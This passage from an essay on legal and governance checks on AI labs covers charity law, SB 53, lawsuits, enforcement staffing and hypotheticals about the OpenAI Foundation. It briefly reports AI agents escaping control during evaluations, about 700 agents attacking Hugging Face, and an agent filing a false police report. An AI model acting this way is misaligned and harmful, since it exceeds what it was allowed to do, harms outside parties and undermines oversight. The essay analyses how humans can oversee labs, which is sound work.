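Delaware's subchapter on benefit corporations requires no special vote to give up that status, so the ordinary rules for amending a certificate of incorporation apply unless the company has adopted stricter ones. Under the ordinary rules, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% could be enough to approve a change, but a board whose majority is elected by the trust would first have to propose it. Stokel-Walker reports that changing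 Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. A change would therefore probably be harder there than it was at xAI.

### Laws that apply to any lab

State officials can still sue a lab for misleading or endangering the public. The unfair-competition and nuisance laws behind California's case against OpenAI apply equally to Anthropic.

SB 53, California's law for large AI developers, also covers Anthropic, but its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for such a large company. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law also lets developers decide much of what their safety frameworks contain, so a company can openly weaken its promises and then comply with the weaker version.

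When Anthropic went public, it offered 980 million shares at $83, for a total of about $81 billion. The buyers became a new set of potential plaintiffs under securities law, which lets them sue if the registration statement contained a materially false claim or a misleading omission. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI, and investors could make a similar argument if an accident caused the shares to fall. But they would be suing to recover their own losses, and securities law allows a company to keep taking a risk that it has described accurately.

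Other groups have tried to stop the risk itself. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The claim does not depend on whether a defendant has a public benefit in its certificate, as two of the five do.

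Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits that filed it also cite executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. They object to five practices, including recursive self-improvement by AI systems and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

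The nonprofits may find it easier to establish standing to sue than the Hershey school's alumni did. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. The remedy they want, a freeze on the work of five leading AI companies, is a bigger obstacle because California judges may decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy that belong to legislators or regulators. An order against particular unsafe tests would be easier to justify and enforce.

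Private lawsuits can also discourage AI labs from slowing development. In September 2026, an antitrust suit based on the interests of paid subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Anthropic says a slowdown has to cover the whole industry, but agreeing to one with its competitors could expose it to this kind of claim.

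## When outsiders should step into a lab's governance

Outsiders have intervened in charities for very different reasons, and how long each case took depended largely on whether the board gave in.

| Case | Trigger | Who acted | Remedy | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Angels, 1971–77 | Plan to lease out a hospital and fund clinics | Attorney general | Court rejected the plan | 6 years | Hospital kept its old site until 1989 |
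| Buck Trust, 1984–86 | Plan to spend money outside Marin County | Attorney general opposed the trustee | Court refused the change | 2½ years | Trustee resigned; money stayed in Marin |
| Kirby Foundation, 1986–91 | Family control; share swap with a company the directors partly owned | Ousted directors and attorney general | None | 5 years | Directors won |
| Adelphi, 1996–97 | President's pay; trustees' contracts | Professors and others, through the Regents | Removal of 18 of 19 trustees | 9 months | New board dismissed the president |
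| Bishop Estate, 1997–99 | Trustees' pay and conduct | Attorney general, probate court, IRS | Temporary removal of trustees | 28 months | All five trustees left for good |
| CareFirst, 2001–03 | Sale to a for-profit insurer | Insurance commissioner | Sale rejected | Over a year | CareFirst stayed nonprofit |
| Hershey sale, 2002 | Plan to sell the chocolate company | Attorney general | Injunction | 5 weeks | Trustees gave up the sale |
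| Barnes Foundation, 2002–04 | Request to move a gallery | Trustees, with the attorney general's support | Court changed the founder's terms | 2 years | Gallery moved |
| Cooper Union, 2013–15 | Vote to charge tuition | Professors, students and alumni; attorney general | Settlement with a monitor | Over 2 years, then 9 under the decree | Free tuition partly restored |
| Sweet Briar, 2015 | Vote to close a college | County attorney and alumnae; attorney general | Settlement giving critics a board majority | 4 months | College stayed open |
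| Trump Foundation, 2018–19 | Use of a charity by a political campaign | Attorney general | Agreed dissolution; $2 million payment | 17 months | Eight charities got the money |
| NRA, 2020–24 | Executives' spending | Attorney general | Repayment; ban on its former chief; new controls | 4 years 4 months | NRA survived without a monitor |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Plan to end the nonprofit's control | Two attorneys general | Negotiated promises | 1 year | Nonprofit kept control |

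*Durations are approximate and run from the first public or legal step to the main outcome.*

Famous cases are a poor guide to how officials normally use this power. Most of these charities were rich or well known, and several of their boards fought hard. Brody notes that much enforcement, perhaps most of it, never leads to a court decision, and she warns against treating anecdotes as data. The table leaves out boards that corrected a mistake after one letter from the state, so it probably makes intervention look slower and harsher than it usually is. It also leaves out charities that nobody investigated, including some that needed it.

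### How many people do this work

The best national figures on charity oversight staff are more than a decade old. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 lawyers and other staff who oversaw charities in 48 states and other jurisdictions, an average of 7.4 each. But 31% of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, and only 19% had ten or more.

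States probably still have only about 355 staff overseeing charities. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), who are charity regulators themselves, report in *Charitable Oversight* that states' resources for this work have barely changed. The IRS granted tax exemption to more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023. At that staffing level, this is roughly 850 new charities per staff member.

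There is no good figure for how often these offices act. Lott and colleagues asked which methods offices used, not how many cases they brought, and found that 98% wrote to charities about problems, 88% reached settlements and 79% used injunctions or other formal litigation. Fundraising abuse was the most common area of enforcement (62%), well ahead of governance (36%). Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* suggests that resources may affect how much a state enforces, but its data do not measure the amount of enforcement. NASCO, the regulators' national association, lists cases by state in its *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024), but the list does not show how many complaints the states turned down.

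A dispute over an AI lab would therefore be very different from most of these offices' usual work. They would probably need outside lawyers and bankers, as Delaware did for OpenAI.

### The case for acting early

Some people want attorneys general to step in early and firmly, because a charity's assets exist for the public and hardly anyone else can defend them. Atkins and colleagues point out that a charity's directors have no financial stake in how well it runs, so they lack an owner's reason to watch it closely. Waiting is also a risk, because a court may be unable or unwilling to reverse a deal once investors have paid for their shares.

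Kurie concludes from Hershey's history that a charity can use a company's power for the public good "only under relentless external scrutiny". Nothing obliged the Hershey trustees to keep control of the company, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors can also choose to give up control of OpenAI. Kurie thinks outside groups such as EyesOnOpenAI help, even though they cannot compel anyone to act, because they make it politically risky for officials to do nothing.

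Some recent evidence supports this view. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 promises, which gave the Foundation's safety committee the power to overrule the company.

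The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back. Outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed or why.

An attorney general can act early without drastic measures, for example by demanding documents, asking a judge to delay a deal for a few weeks, or pressing for a proper staff for the safety committee. Jill Horwitz told Axios that the organisation should pay for its own oversight "because the entity has all the money". California's memorandum applies this idea to reviews of major transactions.

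Supporters of early action can argue in reply to Brody that holding OpenAI to its own stated purpose does not impose the state's preferences on it. They can also argue to those who prefer a specialist regulator that attorneys general can sue now, whereas a new agency would need a new law.

### The case for leaving it to the board

Brody would leave most decisions to directors. Her main objection to attorneys general is that they answer to local voters, while a charity serves the people its founders and donors chose, who may live in another state. This tempts attorneys general to treat a charity's wealth as belonging to the community around it, which Brody calls parochialism. She also notes that cynics see them as aspiring governors.

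One of her examples is the Terra Foundation for the Arts, an Illinois charity that was short of money and considered moving to Washington, D.C. After the attorney general intervened, its board decided instead to close its museum and lend its major works to the Art Institute of Chicago. This kept the art in Illinois, whether or not more people would have seen it in Washington.

The for-profit chain HCA won the bidding for Health Midwest, a nonprofit hospital group in Missouri and Kansas, with an offer of $1.125 billion. Both states' attorneys general sued to remove Health Midwest's directors, claiming they had abandoned its charitable purpose, but Brody says that no politician wanted to stop the sale. The settlements gave each state its own foundation, closely supervised by its attorney general, with about $520 million between the two. If she is right, the attorneys general used the claim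 about purpose mainly to bargain over the money.

Charities usually settle, so officials who overreach seldom face a challenge. Brody fears that boards will therefore take fewer risks and that fewer people will volunteer to serve on them. Larkin's review for Philanthropy Roundtable criticises the Hershey intervention because Fisher never alleged that the trustees had broken the terms of the trust. The fall in Hershey's share price suggests the school lost a lot of money when the sale collapsed.

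OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California fits Brody's account. Her argument is weaker on safety, because a Californian who wants OpenAI to test its models carefully wants much the same thing as someone in Kenya. She was also writing about charities whose mistakes fall mostly on the people they serve, as a hospital's do, whereas an AI lab's directors can harm people who have never used its products.

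Mark Sidel, a law professor whom Brody quotes, is more comfortable with politicians' role in overseeing charities. He argues that few institutions can do the job and that Americans have chosen to leave it to politicians. Voters can at least dismiss an attorney general who gets it wrong. But Hawaii's attorney general lost her post after an investigation that was largely right.

Defenders of deference argue, with good reason, that outsiders often know too little to act early. Not For Private Gain's own assessment lists many of OpenAI's promises as "presumed compliant" because the facts are private. That uncertainty could justify demanding documents, but not replacing directors. Brody warns that any new specialist regulator would have its own priorities and might regulate some charities too much and others too little.

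### The case for a specialist regulator

Charity law may be the wrong tool for judging whether an AI system is safe. A state's lawyers can learn from minutes and invoices that a director hid an interest in a contract, but not whether a test environment will contain a model that is good at hacking. Charity law also does not cover labs that no charity controls. A specialist agency could employ engineers, apply the same tests to all labs and inspect a model before its release.

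Maryland's insurance commissioner had some of these advantages when he reviewed the CareFirst sale, which needed his approval. Reformers have proposed specialist bodies for charities too. Owens (2013), in *Charity Oversight*, suggested combining self-regulation with government oversight, as American securities markets do. Brody describes James Fishman's plan for local commissions of 15 unpaid citizens, eight chosen by the governor and seven by the attorney general. Such commissions might supervise directors better than an overworked state office does, but they would be no better at testing an AI model.

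California's SB 53 shows the weakness of a law that relies on a lab's own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework", written partly to comply with SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and largely covers models that the company deploys externally. The attack on Hugging Face came from internal testing, which may help explain why California did not cite SB 53 in its lawsuit. A regulator with the power to write minimum standards could close this gap.

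The federal government has so far leaned towards self-regulation. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2026) that companies were beginning to adopt President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework. Owens's model also needs a government body with the power to step in when self-regulation fails.

Supporters of a specialist regulator can respond to Brody that a board's good faith does little to help a company that the lab's models have attacked. They can respond to people who want attorneys general to act early that a loyal board may still approve an unsafe model, because loyal directors are not necessarily competent to judge its safety.

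The best answer to those who favor regulation is that it sets a minimum for everybody, and OpenAI promised more. An agency that enforced general rules would have no particular reason to protect the safety committee's power to halt a release. A new agency might also take years to build and would have to recruit from the industry it supervised. Attorneys general are better placed to oversee who controls OpenAI and whether its directors are honest, but they are badly placed to judge whether a model is safe.

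### Where the comparison with charities weakens

Charity law can handle beneficiaries whom nobody can name, such as a school's future pupils, but OpenAI's beneficiaries are an extreme case. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Only Delaware residents can vote for or against her, and they number about one million, or roughly one in 8,000 of the people she is supposed to represent.

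Brody objects to officials who confuse a charity's beneficiaries with the general public. That objection is weaker for OpenAI, whose intended beneficiaries are all of humanity. An attorney general who protects the public from OpenAI's models is therefore enforcing the charity's purpose. But people's interests conflict, so a judge would have much less guidance in applying this purpose than one such as educating orphans. A patient with a fatal disease may want OpenAI to immediately release a model that speeds up drug research, while a hospital that fears cyberattacks may want the company to hold it back.

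The harm may also be irreversible, a concern that helped persuade Judge Morgan to hold up the Hershey sale. The same reasoning can apply to an AI release. Let p be the probability that the release causes harm that no later court order could repair, L the cost of that harm and D the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × L > D.

If a month's delay would cost $500 million and the harm would cost $100 billion, waiting is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.5%. That threshold is low, and the calculation is easy to abuse because anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify stopping almost anything. An official would need evidence for the probability, such as failed tests or earlier escapes. Waiting could also do lasting harm if a less careful lab got ahead in the meantime.

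Courts can bring in some of the expertise they lack. Brody notes that a judge who doubts a board's independence can appoint a special master or special trustees, as Hawaii's probate court did for the Bishop Estate's tax dispute. A judge in an AI case could appoint researchers. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. But outside investigators depend on a lab's records, and experts agree much less on what makes a model safe than on what makes a price fair.

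Speed is a bigger problem. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office says the Hugging Face attack lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible. California served its subpoena almost eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and sued exactly four months after the disclosure. That was quick compared with charity cases such as the NRA's, which lasted longer than ChatGPT has existed.

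Judges can act quickly when they only need to keep things as they are, as when Morgan ruled the day after a hearing. Discovering and proving a problem takes much longer. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's own staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". An attorney general who meets executives once a quarter is unlikely to hear about such a decision in time. Someone inside the lab needs both the information and the power to act on it, and outsiders may achieve more by protecting that person's position in advance than by suing afterwards.

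### If the OpenAI Foundation gave up its controlling shares

The following hypothetical cases test how these powers would work at OpenAI. Suppose the Foundation's board votes nine to two to exchange the Foundation's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors, for additional ordinary shares. The nine who vote in favor also sit on the company's board.

The vote alone would not break California's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI, under which the Foundation's board decides whether to give up these shares. But the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a "change of control", an undefined phrase that would very probably cover this exchange. That notice could be the state's last reliable warning, because the Foundation can veto a change to the company's mission only while it holds the shares, and it must notify the state only when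 it is about to consent to something.

Either attorney general could sue, and the two dissenting directors probably could too, as the minority trustees did in *Holt*. Delaware's attorney general might have the simpler claim. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned disputes over the scope of his office's authority and over whether California or Delaware law applies. It did not argue them in detail, but it could raise them in court.

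If the nine directors stood to gain personally, *Oberly* would require them to prove that the exchange was entirely fair. Otherwise, the attorney general would have to show that the exchange clearly threatened the charity's purpose. Losing control of an AI lab would be strong evidence of such a threat.

Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz made a related argument against OpenAI's first plan in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). They doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit control would meet the cy pres test for changing a charity's purpose.

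The nine directors would answer that they were keeping the purpose and changing only the means, and that California had accepted in a memorandum that they might give up the shares one day. The state could reply that the same memorandum requires them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", so their power to decide does not free them from their duties.

The best remedy would be an injunction within the 21 days, before anyone had relied on the exchange. If a judge allowed it to go ahead, somebody would have to price the control. Suppose investors thought OpenAI was worth 10% more without it. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the gain would be $125 billion. The Foundation's present stake of about 22% would rise by

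22% × $125 billion = $27.5 billion,

and the other shareholders would receive $97.5 billion unless the Foundation bargained for part of it. Chan Loui and Horwitz would require payment for the lost control and a board on which most members had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. They would also give the charity the job of monitoring AI companies. Such a charity could criticise an unsafe release but could no longer stop it.

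### If management ignored an order to halt a release

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee orders the company to hold back a model that failed a safety test, and the chief executive releases it the next morning.

The judge would need to decide only whether the committee had the power to give the order, whether it did so, and whether the company disobeyed. A plaintiff would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. Even Brody might accept intervention here, because the court would be upholding a charity's decision instead of replacing it.

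The Foundation should act first. It could dismiss the company's directors, or sue the company under the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety. But either step would normally need a majority of the Foundation's board, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company. If the Foundation did nothing, Bonta could sue it in San Francisco under the memorandum, which promises the committee the power to halt a release. He could also accuse the Foundation's directors of neglecting its mission. He would need to sue the company too, since an order against the Foundation alone might not stop the release. Committee members could try to sue as directors of the Foundation.

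The company would probably argue that the order fell outside the committee's remit. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Management could call the launch a commercial matter, or claim that the committee had only given advice. Kolter described the earlier delays as formal requests, and the company complied, so nobody has tested what happens when it refuses. The committee could strengthen any future case by putting its orders and reasons in writing.

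In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, which could require OpenAI to take the model offline. The order would work only if OpenAI still hosted the model. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people could have copied them and no court could recover every copy. If the attorney general has any warning, he should go to court before the launch. He could later seek the removal of Foundation directors who let the company ignore the order.

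If the committee had never given an order, the state would lose most of these advantages and would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith or failed to inform themselves.

### If directors approved a contract with a firm they partly owned

Suppose OpenAI's company agrees to buy $5 billion of electricity from a supplier, although a rival offered the same power for $4 billion. Two people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards together own 10% of the supplier. Ignoring taxes and other costs, their share of the extra $1 billion is $100 million. The Foundation bears 22% of the loss, or $220 million, and the company's other shareholders bear the rest.

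The state might not find out, because the memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees but does not require notice of a contract like this. A stock market listing would help, since listed American companies must disclose large deals with their directors.

More parties could sue than in either of the other cases. An attorney general or another director could sue to protect the charity, and shareholders could sue on the company's behalf because it had overpaid. Investors and the charity would both want the money back.

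The case would depend mostly on documents showing who owned the supplier, who voted and whether anyone compared the bids. If the two owners had controlled the decision or hidden their interest, they would have to prove that the contract was fair, and the $4 billion offer would make that difficult. They might argue that California's self-dealing statute for charities does not cover a purchase by a charity's subsidiary. A shareholder could avoid that dispute by relying on the duties the two owners owed the company under Delaware law.

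A judge could make the two directors give up their $100 million gain or repay the company's whole loss. The judge could also cancel the rest of the contract if OpenAI had another source of power. Under *Oberly*, a court could also remove the two directors from the Foundation's board while letting OpenAI keep electricity it needed.
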